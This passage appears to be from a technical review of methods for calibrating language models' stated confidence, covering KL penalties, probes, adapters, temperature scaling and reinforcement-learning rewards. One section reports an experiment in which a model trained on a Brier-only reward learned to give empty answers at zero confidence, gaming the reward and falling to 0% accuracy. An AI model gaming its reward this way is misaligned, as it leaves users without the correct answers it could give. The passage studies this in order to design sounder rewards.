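The amount of training doesn't explain the difference, since both studies trained on roughly 30,000 to 50,000 examples, counting repeats. Adapter size doesn't explain it either. Jang and colleagues used a LoRA rank of 128, which gives training much more room to change the model than Senoglu and colleagues' rank of 8.

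The prompts may matter more. Jang and colleagues' model received the confidence question only after it had finished answering, so an adapter could learn to take effect only when that question was present. Senoglu and colleagues asked for the rationale, answer and confidence in a single prompt, so the confidence request was present while the model answered. They also trained the model on questions with the image replaced by a black one, and on questions with altered answer options, to teach it to lower its confidence when evidence was missing. Neither study varied these features separately, so their individual effects are unknown.

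### Does equal accuracy mean equal answers?

With the penalty, MedGemma answered a net 16 more of the 2,000 PMC-VQA questions correctly. Many more answers may have changed, since gains and losses cancel out in the net figure. The confidence-training studies above report accuracy, not the number of changed answers.

Researchers who compress language models have counted changed answers directly. Compression stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory, and it is supposed to leave the model's behavior unchanged. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) measures "flips", the share of answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and finds that they correlate well with KL divergence from the original model. Flips don't include changes from one wrong answer to another.

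*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) counts any change in the model's top choice as a flip, and finds that flips grow roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. To see why, suppose compression shifts the gap between the top two tokens' logits by a small amount s. The KL divergence grows with s², as in the two-answer formula from the previous section. The top choice changes only if the original gap was smaller than s and the shift favored the second token. If small gaps of every size are about equally common, the share of choices that flip grows with s, and therefore with √KL.

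A fair number of answers can therefore change even when the KL divergence is small. Reducing the divergence to a hundredth only reduces flips to about a tenth. In the paper's experiments, the median divergence rose 380-fold, from 0.0009 nats with 8 bits per weight to 0.340 with 3 bits, but the square-root rule predicts only about 19 times as many flips.

The rule also gives a rough estimate of how much a stronger penalty reduces drift. When drift is small, the change in an answer's probability is proportional to 1/κ, so the divergence is proportional to 1/κ² and the share of answers that flip is proportional to 1/κ. If 4% of answers changed at κ = 1, about 2% would change at κ = 2 and 0.4% at κ = 10.

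Most of these flips would occur on questions where the original model gave two answers nearly equal probability. If its choice was little better than a guess between the two, switching is about as likely to help as to hurt. That would explain why accuracy hardly moves even when many answers change.

These results may not carry over exactly to confidence training. Rounding weights disturbs a model roughly at random, while training pushes it in a consistent direction and may change some kinds of answers much more than others. An easy check would be to run the original and tuned models on the same questions with greedy decoding and count the answers that differ.

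### Does KL divergence predict forgetting?

The drop on PMC-VQA is an example of forgetting, in which a model trained on one task gets worse at others. A developer can't test a model on all the other tasks, so it would help if divergence on the training task predicted how much the model forgets.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that a fine-tuned model's KL divergence from the original predicts how much it forgets. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, using supervised training on example answers for some copies and reinforcement learning for others. They then measured how much each copy's performance had fallen on six unrelated tests, including MMLU and a coding test. The forward KL divergence from the original model, measured only on the new task, accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. The size of the weight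 changes did not consistently predict forgetting.

The study also used a small image network to test whether divergence from the original model causes forgetting. The network was trained to recognize handwritten digits and items of clothing, then trained further only to tell odd digits from even ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit, so there were many ways to be perfectly accurate. Divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Training on the correct labels that stayed closest to the original network's outputs caused less forgetting than any other method tried, including reinforcement learning. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, though it comes from a very small network.

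*Retaining by Doing* (2025) finds a weaker link in language models. Across its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL divergence and the loss of accuracy on other tasks was 0.52, so a straight-line fit would account for only about 27% of the variation. Some models diverged more than others but forgot less. The paper estimates each divergence from 100 examples, so noise may have lowered the correlation. As in *RL's Razor*, reinforcement learning produced both less divergence and less forgetting than supervised training.

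This helps explain why a penalty on OmniMedVQA answers also protected accuracy on PMC-VQA. But both papers study training meant to change the answers. Confidence training has to change the confidence tokens, so the divergence over the whole output can't stay near zero even if the divergence over the answers does. Neither paper tests whether divergence in those few tokens leads to as much forgetting as divergence in the answers.

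## Can the answers be kept fixed without a penalty?

A developer needs a KL penalty only when training changes the same weights that write the answers. If the original weights keep writing them, the answers can't drift. The main alternatives compare with the penalty as follows:

| Method | How firmly it holds the answers | Extra cost | Quality of the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Approximately | Some extra work in training | Good in most tests |
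| Probe on a frozen model | Exactly | Almost none | Good on multiple choice, weaker on open questions |
| Adapter switched on after the answer | Exactly | Rereading the whole conversation | As good as the fine-tuning |
| Activated LoRA | Exactly | Reading a short query | Close to an ordinary adapter, on limited evidence |
| Temperature scaling | Exactly | Almost none | Better calibrated, but no better at ranking answers |
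| Log loss on the model's own answers | Approximately | Slightly less than a KL penalty | Varies between models |

### A probe on a frozen model

A probe takes the model's internal activations h at some point in the text and computes P(correct) = g(h), where g is a small classifier. Training changes only g, so the KL divergence from the original model is zero on every prompt, whereas a penalty only keeps the average low on the prompts it covers. Training a probe also takes little compute, because the activations never change and the software only has to compute them once.

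In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor and colleagues compared a probe on the last layer with two kinds of fine-tuning. One added a LoRA adapter beneath the probe, so that training could also change the activations. The other trained an adapter and took P(correct) from the reply to the uncertainty query. The probe alone beat the untrained methods on multiple-choice MMLU. It fell short on open questions, where good results required both the adapter and the query. The probe also transferred poorly from multiple-choice questions to open ones. An adapter trained with the query on multiple-choice questions did better on open questions than a probe trained on them.

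A simpler probe did badly even on multiple choice. In *Calibration-Tuning*, Kapoor and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the last layer and got an ECE of 20.3%. Fine-tuning gave 12.1%, and prompting the original model with the uncertainty query gave 15.3%.

The gap is smaller in *ConfTuner*, where Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to write its confidence as a number. They compared it with classifiers of the same shape as the model's output layer, trained on the frozen model's last activations. These are averages over five sets of questions:

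| Source of confidence | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 0.674 | 0.108 |
| Frozen model, classifier started from the model's own output weights | 0.656 | 0.131 |
| Frozen model, classifier started from random weights | 0.634 | 0.200 |

Starting from the model's own output weights closed about half of the AUROC gap and three quarters of the ECE gap. The uncertainty query may have helped in Kapoor and colleagues' tests for the same reason, since it lets training start from what the model already associates with "yes" and "no". Li and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to information that the last activations don't contain. Fine-tuning can teach the model to carry that information forward, but a probe can only use what the activations already contain. None of these experiments rules out better probes on earlier layers.

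Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025), in *Activated LoRA*, report a much lower error for a probe on IBM's Granite 3.2 8B. For a large and varied set of questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and trained a three-layer network on the activations behind its reply. After temperature scaling, the probe's ECE on test data was 0.02, which is excellent calibration, though a low ECE alone doesn't show that the probe can tell wrong answers from right ones.

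### Switching an adapter on after the answer

Fine-tuning can also leave the answers unchanged if the software keeps the adapter off while the original model writes the answer and turns the adapter on only for the uncertainty query that follows.

Kapoor and colleagues did this in their main experiments, so the penalty didn't change the answers they delivered. It only improved the calibration of the adapter's replies.

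The judge doesn't have to share the answering model's weights. Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to rate the answers of GPT-4o, which they could not fine-tune. Across five sets of questions, Llama's ratings had an average ECE of 0.097 and an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.164 and 0.59 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence.

An adapter takes little memory. Senoglu and colleagues trained 3.2 million weights for MedGemma 4B, which is 0.075% of the model. The larger cost is rereading. As a language model reads, each attention layer computes two vectors for every token, called a key and a value, which later tokens use to retrieve information from it. For a token with activations x,

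key = x · W_K and value = x · W_V

These vectors don't change as the text grows, so the software stores them in a key-value (KV) cache. An ordinary adapter replaces W_K with W_K + Δ_K and W_V with W_V + Δ_V. This makes the stored vectors wrong for the adapted model, so it has to reprocess the question, any attached documents and the answer before it can reply.

Greenewald and colleagues avoid this with activated LoRA. Their adapter applies only from a chosen position in the text, such as the start of the uncertainty query:

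key = x · W_K before that position, and x · (W_K + Δ_K) from there on

The same rule applies to the values. Each token depends only on the tokens before it, so everything computed before the chosen position is identical to the original model's computation. The adapter can therefore use the original model's cache.

Suppose the conversation is 10,000 tokens long and the query is 20. An ordinary adapter has to process all 10,020 tokens before it can reply, while an activated one has to process only the 20 in the query. This reduces the work in the attention layers by a factor of about 500, from on the order of 10,020² to on the order of 10,000 × 20.

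Real savings are smaller because of fixed overhead. Greenewald and colleagues timed seven models with up to 14 billion weights, using adapters that wrote 16 tokens about a 256-token answer. The activated adapters finished two to seven times as fast as ordinary ones when the prompt had 250 tokens, and more than 20 times as fast for most models on the longest prompts. The whole process sped up less, since the original model still had to write its answer. For a short trivia question, rereading takes little compute anyway, so activated LoRA matters most for long documents or when several adapters check the same answer.

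The drawback is that an activated adapter can't change how the model reads the question and answer. It can only change how the query attends to them, and Greenewald and colleagues found that this limit sometimes requires a higher rank. They compared the two kinds of adapter on seven tasks with four models, and the median difference in accuracy was zero. Individual results varied widely, however, so the median is a poor guide to how well any particular adapter will work. On rewriting Hindi sentences, Llama 3.1 8B scored 86% with an ordinary adapter and 35% with an activated one. On classifying hate speech in Bengali, it scored 70% with the ordinary adapter and 85% with the activated one.

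They also trained both kinds of adapter to report Granite's confidence as a digit from 0 to 9, which stands for 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. The average error was 0.49 steps for the activated adapter and 0.50 for the ordinary one, or about five percentage points. This error is measured against the confidence from the probe described above, which also supplied the training targets. So an activated adapter can copy the probe about as well as an ordinary one, but the test doesn't directly measure how well either matches the grades.

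Developers can already use the method in vLLM, a popular program for running language models, with the version described in *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025). The original model and an activated adapter can each reuse the other's cache for text that comes before the point where the adapter switches on.

This protects an answer the original model has already written, but later answers can still change if the stated confidence stays in the conversation. Even with its original weights, a model may answer the next question differently if "confidence: 20%" appears after its previous answer. The software can prevent this by removing the confidence from the model's input.

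### Rescaling the confidence afterwards

Temperature scaling also keeps the answers fixed, as long as the software applies it only to the confidence and not to the sampling of answers. Like any strictly increasing function f applied to every confidence, it can't change how the answers rank by confidence, since f(p) > f(q) exactly when p > q.

Suppose a model gives 50 medical answers at 0.9 confidence, of which 25 are right, and 50 history answers at 0.8, of which 45 are right. The history answers deserve more confidence, but no increasing function can put them above the medical ones. The best it can do is come close to reporting 0.7 for everything:

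| Confidence in medical answers | Confidence in history answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.74 |

AUROC rises in the second row only because the flat function produces ties, which replace a ranking that was worse than chance. Matching the third row requires information about the subject, which a probe or a fine-tuned model can use but a method that only rescales a number can't.

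Temperature scaling also needs graded answers, and Kapoor and colleagues found that it worked badly when these came from different datasets. The method in *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) needs no graded answers. It compares the chat model with the pretrained model it came from, which is usually less accurate but better calibrated. If the two models' probabilities can't both be calibrated, and the pretrained model's are, the chat model's must be miscalibrated.

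They illustrate this with two forecasters who predict whether an investment will double in value. The stronger forecaster gives 10% for half the cases and 70% for the rest, an average of 40%. The calibrated one always gives 50%, which means that half the investments do double. The stronger forecaster's average is therefore ten points too low, and the smallest correction that fixes it, measured by squared distance, is to report 20% and 80%.

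This correction improves the Brier score by exactly 0.01 whatever the true rates in the two halves are, as long as they average 50%. This holds even if the stronger forecaster ranks the two halves in the wrong order. For example, if the true rates are 80% and 20%, the corrected forecasts of 20% and 80% still score 0.01 better than the uncorrected ones.

With language models, the pretrained model and the chat model answer the same ungraded questions, and the method finds the smallest change to the chat model's probabilities that is compatible with a calibrated pretrained model. The pretrained model is not needed after that. Kong and colleagues tested three families of models with 8 billion weights on three multiple-choice benchmarks, and report that ECE fell by more than 40% on common benchmarks. The guarantee of improvement weakens as the pretrained model's own calibration error grows.

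Unlike temperature scaling, this method can change the answers. It adjusts the probability of every option, so a different option can become the most probable. Accuracy stayed high in Kong and colleagues' experiments and sometimes rose slightly. A developer who wants no changes could keep the chat model's original choice and take only the confidence for that choice from the adjusted probabilities.

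Kong and colleagues also describe two related methods that use the pretrained model. Luo and colleagues (2025) use the pretrained model's agreement with the chat model to choose a temperature without grades. In one version of *BaseCal*, Tan and colleagues (2026) use the pretrained model to score the chat model's responses. This can't change the responses, but it requires running a second model.

### Training on the model's own answers

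Developers who want one set of weights to produce both the answer and the confidence can replace the KL penalty with ordinary fine-tuning on answers that the original model wrote. *ConfTuner* combines a fine-tuning loss of this kind with a new loss for the confidence.

The confidence loss solves the problem that ordinary training on grades of "100" and "0" teaches a model to write only those two numbers. Li and colleagues instead use the probabilities q₀, …, q_N that the model gives to each possible confidence token, and average the squared error over them:

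loss = Σ_i q_i · (y − i/N)²

They call this the tokenized Brier score. y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and with N = 100 the tokens are the whole numbers from 0 to 100. If answers of some kind are right 70% of the time, a model that always writes "70" has an average loss of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Always writing "100" gives 0.30, and mixing "100" and "0" in a ratio of 70 to 30 gives 0.42. The average loss is linear in the probabilities q_i, so it is lowest when all the probability is on a single token. Li and colleagues prove that this is the token closest to the true chance of being right.

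One grade per question is therefore enough, without sampling many answers to estimate a success rate. Training on 2,000 graded answers took four minutes on four graphics cards. It helps that the confidence is a single token, so the loss can adjust its probabilities directly. This is harder when a model reasons about its confidence first.

The log loss term, −log p_θ(y) on each answer y, protects the answers. Its average over samples from the original model equals the forward KL divergence plus the original model's entropy, which is constant. Suppose the original model answers "Jupiter" with probability 0.7 and "Saturn" with probability 0.3, and training changes these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. The average log loss is 0.6325 and the entropy is 0.6109, so the forward KL divergence is 0.0216.

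But the log loss is noisier than the full KL penalty. At the first training step, the full penalty has no gradient, while under the log loss each sampled "Jupiter" pushes the gap between the two logits up by 0.3 and each "Saturn" pushes it down by 0.7. These pushes cancel only on average. If the training set has one sampled answer per question and training goes over it several times, the model can start to memorize the sampled answers.

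The equivalence also depends on where the answers come from. If the original model writes them by greedy decoding, every training answer to this question is "Jupiter", so the log loss is lowest when the model gives "Jupiter" a probability of 1. Greedy answers would stay the same, but sampled ones would become less varied. If the answers come from an answer key, the term trains the model to give the correct answers instead of keeping it close to the original. Li and colleagues' formula refers to the "true token" at each position, which leaves it unclear where the answers come from. They say the term is meant to keep divergence from the original model low, and Senoglu and colleagues describe it as a loss on the model's own outputs.

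Li and colleagues use this term for only one of the three models in their main results. These are averages over the same five sets of questions, with changes in accuracy measured when the models give their confidence as a percentage:

| Model | Log loss on answers | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 | −2.3 |
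| Qwen2.5 7B | No | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 | −0.6 |
| Ministral 8B | No | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 | −0.6 |

Llama lost the most accuracy even with the extra term, but it might have lost more without it. Li and colleagues compared ECE and AUROC with and without the term, but not accuracy. On HotpotQA, which they trained on, the term lowered Llama's ECE from 0.072 to 0.041. Without it, Llama sometimes repeated itself or left out its confidence. But the term raised Ministral's ECE from 0.103 to 0.180, so it isn't a reliable way to improve calibration.

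Scores on some individual datasets also changed more than the averages did. Ministral lost 5.7 points on StrategyQA, a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning, and gained 5.4 on TruthfulQA. A loss with the right minimum also doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. Qwen's ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.63 to 0.42. For Llama, the better of the two classifiers on the frozen model had an AUROC only 0.018 lower than the fine-tuned model's, and it would have left every answer unchanged.

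### When one set of weights is worth the trouble

Switching on an adapter after each answer is usually better than relying on a penalty when a developer wants to add a confidence estimate to a finished model, because it keeps the answers exactly the same and still allows fine-tuning. A penalty may still be worth keeping for its effect on calibration, but its weight can then be chosen for calibration alone. Stating the confidence after the answer doesn't seem to hurt calibration. When Li and colleagues prompted their tuned Llama to give its confidence first, its average ECE was 0.177 instead of 0.108, though they had trained it to give its confidence last.

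Many uses of confidence also work with separate weights for answers and confidence. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o revise the answers in which Llama was least confident. Choosing these answers by the tuned model's confidence gave up to 9.3% higher accuracy on HotpotQA than choosing the same number by the original model's confidence. The choice requires only the confidence scores, so the software could get them by switching on an adapter.

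A single set of weights makes sense when the software that runs the model can't switch adapters, for example because the developer has to deliver one ordinary model. It also makes sense when the confidence has to come before the answer or in the middle of it, since the stated confidence can then affect what the model writes next. In these cases the developer needs a KL penalty or something like it, and should test the answers again after training.

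The other good reason not to fix the answers is that the developer wants them to change. The tuned models in Jang and colleagues' study checked their work more often and solved more mathematics problems. This was possible only because the confidence training changed the same weights that generate the solutions. Fixing the answers would prevent such improvements, so the developer has to grade new answers as the model changes.

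## What changes when answers and confidence are trained together by reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training and the software grades each one, so the grades always apply to its current answers. The model can learn to solve problems and judge its solutions at the same time, and the developer no longer wants to keep its answers unchanged. But the reward now shapes the answers as well as the confidence, and a badly designed reward can teach a model to give wrong answers even when it could give right ones.

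### One reward for the whole response

The model reads a question and writes its reasoning, an answer and a confidence. The software then computes a reward from the confidence and the grade. Most of the studies below use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each question and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

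Training makes every token more likely in responses with a positive advantage and less likely in responses with a negative one.

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward ignores the stated confidence, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B this way on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, but the model's confidence then distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.50). Its ECE was 0.37, the same as for a model that is right 63% of the time and always reports full confidence.

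### How a calibration reward can favor wrong answers

If the only reward is a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, a model can earn as much from a surely wrong answer at zero confidence as from a surely right answer at full confidence. The Brier reward is −(q − z)², where q is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the model does best by reporting q = p, which earns −p(1 − p) on average. The model can't improve on this when the answer is fixed, but in reinforcement learning it can change p by giving a different answer, and −p(1 − p) reaches its maximum of zero at both p = 0 and p = 1. A blank answer at zero confidence therefore earns zero, and it is much easier to produce than a surely right answer. An honest attempt with a 60% chance of being right earns −0.24 on average, even when the model reports 60%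 confidence.

Damani and colleagues fix this by adding 1 to the reward for a right answer:

reward = z − (q − z)²

The average reward is now p² − (q − p)², where p is the chance that the answer is right and q is the confidence the model reports. Reporting q = p is still best, and it earns p², which increases with p. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. This method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards.

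The bonus λ for a right answer has to be at least 1. With a smaller bonus, the best average reward for an answer with probability p of being right is p² − (1 − λ)p, which is negative when p is below 1 − λ. With λ = 0.5, a model whose best answer has a 40% chance of being right would do better to leave the answer blank.

The choice of scoring rule matters too. These are the average rewards when the model reports its true chance of being right:

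| Chance of being right | Brier score alone | Brier score plus 1 if right | Log score plus 1 if right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With the log score and a bonus of 1, an answer needs about a 65% chance of being right to score higher on average than a blank. A larger bonus lowers this threshold but can't remove it, because the log score's penalty for a confident mistake has no limit.

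### Training with and without the bonus

Damani and colleagues tested the hazard by taking the model that had reached 63.0% accuracy on HotpotQA and training it further with the Brier score as the only reward. Its accuracy fell to 0%. It learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which brought its ECE and Brier score to zero, the best possible value for both. When they applied the same reward only to the tokens after the answer, accuracy was 62.0%.

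In their main experiments, they trained Qwen2.5 7B with the bonus and no KL penalty. They used 20,000 HotpotQA examples and removed one or both of the two essential paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. Before stating its confidence, the model wrote a short analysis of what might be wrong with its answer. They trained other copies on 15,000 mathematics problems. For comparison, they trained a second 7B model as a classifier to judge the answers of the model trained only on correctness.

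| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Mathematics accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Correctness reward and separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. Accuracy on HotpotQA fell by 0.9 points, which could easily be chance on a test of 1,000 questions. On mathematics, however, a separate classifier was much better at ranking answers than the jointly trained model, though it requires running two large models.

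The written analysis accounts for part of the improvement in calibration. When the HotpotQA model was told to skip the analysis, its responses shrank from 249 tokens to 113 and its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below 0.37.

They also tried the log score with a bonus of 1. In a toy game, the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. It could also answer −1, which was always wrong. With the log score, it answered −1 at zero confidence nearly every time, while with the Brier score it predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly and had an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, the log score didn't cause a collapse, but accuracy was 59.5% instead of 62.1%. One possible reason is that the game's instructions offered the −1 option, whereas the HotpotQA model would have had to discover blank answers. The incentive to leave answers blank is also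 weaker than with the Brier score alone. At a 60% chance of being right, an answer with honest confidence scores only 0.07 less than a blank, instead of 0.24 less.

### Rewarding only the confidence

The log score is safe if the reward can't influence the answer. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) has the model write its answer first, then treats that answer as part of the prompt. The model adds its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, which is rescaled to a probability q. The reward is log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one, with a small adjustment to keep the logarithm finite at 0 and 10. The model is trained only on the confidence tokens, using the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm.

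On TriviaQA, this cut Llama 3 8B's ECE from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised its AUROC from 0.586 to 0.859, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. For four other models with 3 to 9 billion weights, accuracy changed by between −1.7 and +1.4 points.

Training changes the same weights that produce the answers, so the answers could have drifted, and Bani-Harouni and colleagues describe no KL penalty. Their prompt asks for the answer and the confidence together. Senoglu and colleagues' medical study used the same kind of combined prompt, and accuracy fell sharply without a penalty. A combined prompt therefore isn't enough to cause such a drop. Trivia answers are only a few words long, so they have less room to drift than a written medical rationale.

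A probe on a frozen model came close to these results, with an ECE of 0.019 and an AUROC of 0.817. Damani and colleagues got a much weaker result on HotpotQA when they rewarded only the analysis and confidence, with an ECE of 0.08 but an AUROC of only 0.53. They suggest that a model already trained heavily on correctness may be a poor starting point, and that learning to answer may help a model learn to judge its answers.

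### What a KL penalty does to the answers

Reinforcement learning often includes a KL penalty to keep the model close to the original. Training then maximizes

average reward − β · KL(p_θ ‖ p₀)

where p₀ is the original model, p_θ is the model in training and β is the weight of the penalty. This objective has a known solution, which Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models*, use to study overconfidence. The best probability for a response y is

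p_θ(y) = p₀(y) · exp(reward(y) / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. With a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, every right answer gets the same factor, so training multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(1/β):

| Original chance of a right answer | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.92 | More than 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.996 |

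Unlike in supervised confidence training, the developer wants the answers to improve, and a stronger KL penalty limits that improvement. The penalty still preserves differences that don't affect the reward. If the original model wrote "New York City" slightly more often than "NYC", the optimal trained model keeps the same ratio between them.

A KL penalty doesn't fix a reward that favors wrong answers. Suppose a model initially attempts 99% of questions honestly, with a 60% chance of being right on each, and leaves the other 1% blank. With the Brier score alone, a blank scores 0.24 higher on average than an honest attempt, so training multiplies the odds of a blank by exp(0.24/β), where β is the penalty's weight. The model would then leave a blank 1.3% of the time at β = 1, 10% at β = 0.1, and almost always at β = 0.01. Damani and colleagues likewise expect that a KL penalty could reduce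 the collapse but would not remove the pressure toward wrong answers.

As in supervised training, a KL penalty that covers the confidence tokens also limits how much the reported confidence changes. Suppose a kind of answer is right half the time, and the original model reports 90% confidence on 95% of such answers and 50% confidence on the rest. Reporting 50% instead of 90% improves the expected Brier score by 0.16. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, the best solution still reports 90% on 79% of these answers. With β = 0.01, it reports 50% almost every time.

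#### Confidence from sample agreement

Weakening the penalty has a different effect on confidence that comes from agreement among samples. The table above describes a model that can learn which answer is right on each question, but on new questions a model often can't identify the right answer.

Take a large set of questions with two plausible answers each. The model gives its favorite 60% of the time, and the favorite is right on 60% of the questions, so agreement is well calibrated. If the model has no way to recognize the exceptions, the favorite earns 0.6 on average and the alternative 0.4. Training multiplies the favorite's odds by exp(0.2/β):

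| Penalty weight | Share of samples that agree | Accuracy of the favorite |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60% | 60% |
| β = 1 | 65% | 60% |
| β = 0.5 | 69% | 60% |
| β = 0.1 | 92% | 60% |

Giving the favorite answer more often increases the model's reward, since it raises the accuracy of a single sample from 52% to 58% at β = 0.1. But agreement among samples no longer indicates how likely the answer is to be right. Biéchy and colleagues prove more generally that if training with a weak KL penalty has made a model overconfident, a somewhat stronger penalty would lower the ECE of sample agreement, given enough samples. The proof concerns the ideal solution, which real training only approximates.

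#### A case where a penalty might have helped

Damani and colleagues trained another mathematics model with a short supervised stage before RLCR, to improve its written analysis. This raised its AUROC on mathematics from 0.67 to 0.78, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR alone. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the space for the final answer. Adding a line to the prompt against putting arbitrary numbers there raised accuracy to 49.8%. Damani and colleagues suggest that a small KL penalty or more varied training questions would have reduced the problem. A KL penalty is good at preventing this sort of change, because the mathematics reward does not favor writing numbers in answers about other subjects.

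### Models that rarely report low confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model gets feedback only on the confidence levels it tries. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not improve, and the model kept choosing from a few high confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath, a hard problem set, than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

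They trace this to the size of the training signal. If the model writes confidence value i with probability π_i, the slope of the average reward with respect to that value's logit is

π_i · (average reward for value i − average reward over all values)

Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right and the model reports either 90% or 50% confidence. If it reports each half the time, the slope for "50%" is 0.04. If it reports 50% only 1% of the time, the slope is 0.0016, about 25 times smaller. Sampling makes this worse, because a group of eight responses has a 92% chance of containing no 50% report for the algorithm to compare with the others.

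Their remedy, CalibSFT, is the supervised stage with mixed labels that an earlier section described. It teaches the model to use the whole range of confidence before reinforcement learning begins. They tested it with five reinforcement learning methods, including RLCR, *Rewarding Doubt* and DCPO, a method by Ma and colleagues that scores the answer and confidence tokens separately. These are averages over eight sets of mathematics problems:

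| Method | Supervised stage first | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward | No | 64.2% | 0.315 | 0.732 |
| RLCR | No | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 |
| RLCR | Yes | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 |
| *Rewarding Doubt* | No | 65.6% | 0.169 | 0.811 |
| *Rewarding Doubt* | Yes | 67.6% | 0.143 | 0.870 |
| DCPO | No | 64.7% | 0.122 | 0.782 |
| DCPO | Yes | 64.8% | 0.104 | 0.851 |

The supervised stage improved ECE and AUROC for all five methods, and accuracy rose by 1.2 points on average. The model also trains on correct solutions during this stage, so the accuracy gain may not come from better confidence estimates. Used on its own, however, the stage slightly lowered accuracy.

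The results also fit a difference between two models in Damani and colleagues' experiments. RLCR cut ECE on HotpotQA to 0.03 for Qwen2.5 7B but only to 0.23 for Qwen3 8B, the model that Wang and colleagues found stuck at high confidence. Neither group checked whether being stuck at high confidence caused the difference.

### Reading the confidence from two tokens

Another way around the problem is to compute the confidence from token probabilities instead of sampling it. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) do this during reinforcement learning, with a method called CREDO. They reserve two tokens, H and L, and compute the confidence as c = p(H) / ( p(H) + p(L) ). Kapoor and colleagues did the same with the replies to their uncertainty query. In CREDO, a correctness reward trains the reasoning and answer, while ordinary gradient descent on (c − t)² trains the confidence.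 The target t mixes the answer's own grade with the share of right answers in its group, so it has the same advantage and drawback as CalibSFT's mixed labels.

The calculation has two advantages over a written number. Randomness in a written number adds to the squared error. If a model writes 0.9 half the time and 0.5 half the time for the same answer, its average squared error is 0.04 higher than if it always wrote 0.7. A model can avoid this added error by always writing the same number for a given answer, but the models in the study ended up using a handful of numbers for all their answers, right and wrong.

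Using two tokens also gives the algorithm more information during training. Every response shows which direction the confidence should move and how far it is from the target, even if the model would never have written a low number. When the model writes its confidence as a number, the algorithm learns only which of the sampled numbers received a higher reward.

Fan and colleagues also use the confidence to improve the answers. They give more weight to responses whose grade is surprising, such as a wrong answer at high confidence:

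weight = 1 + κ · ( |z − c| − group's average of |z − c| )

They trained Qwen3 8B on mathematics. The figures for GRPO with a correctness reward, RLCR and DCPO are averages over three runs, and those for CREDO come from a single run:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward | 70.6% | 0.199 | 0.775 |
| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.159 | 0.831 |
| DCPO | 72.2% | 0.217 | 0.848 |
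| CREDO | 75.3% | 0.094 | 0.933 |
| CREDO without the extra weighting | 72.1% | 0.122 | 0.904 |

The higher AUROC helps when the model answers only the half of the questions on which it is most confident. It gets 98.6% of them right with CREDO, compared with 95.2% with RLCR. The developer can also choose from 372 confidence cutoffs with CREDO, but only 15 with RLCR, which produces few distinct confidence values.

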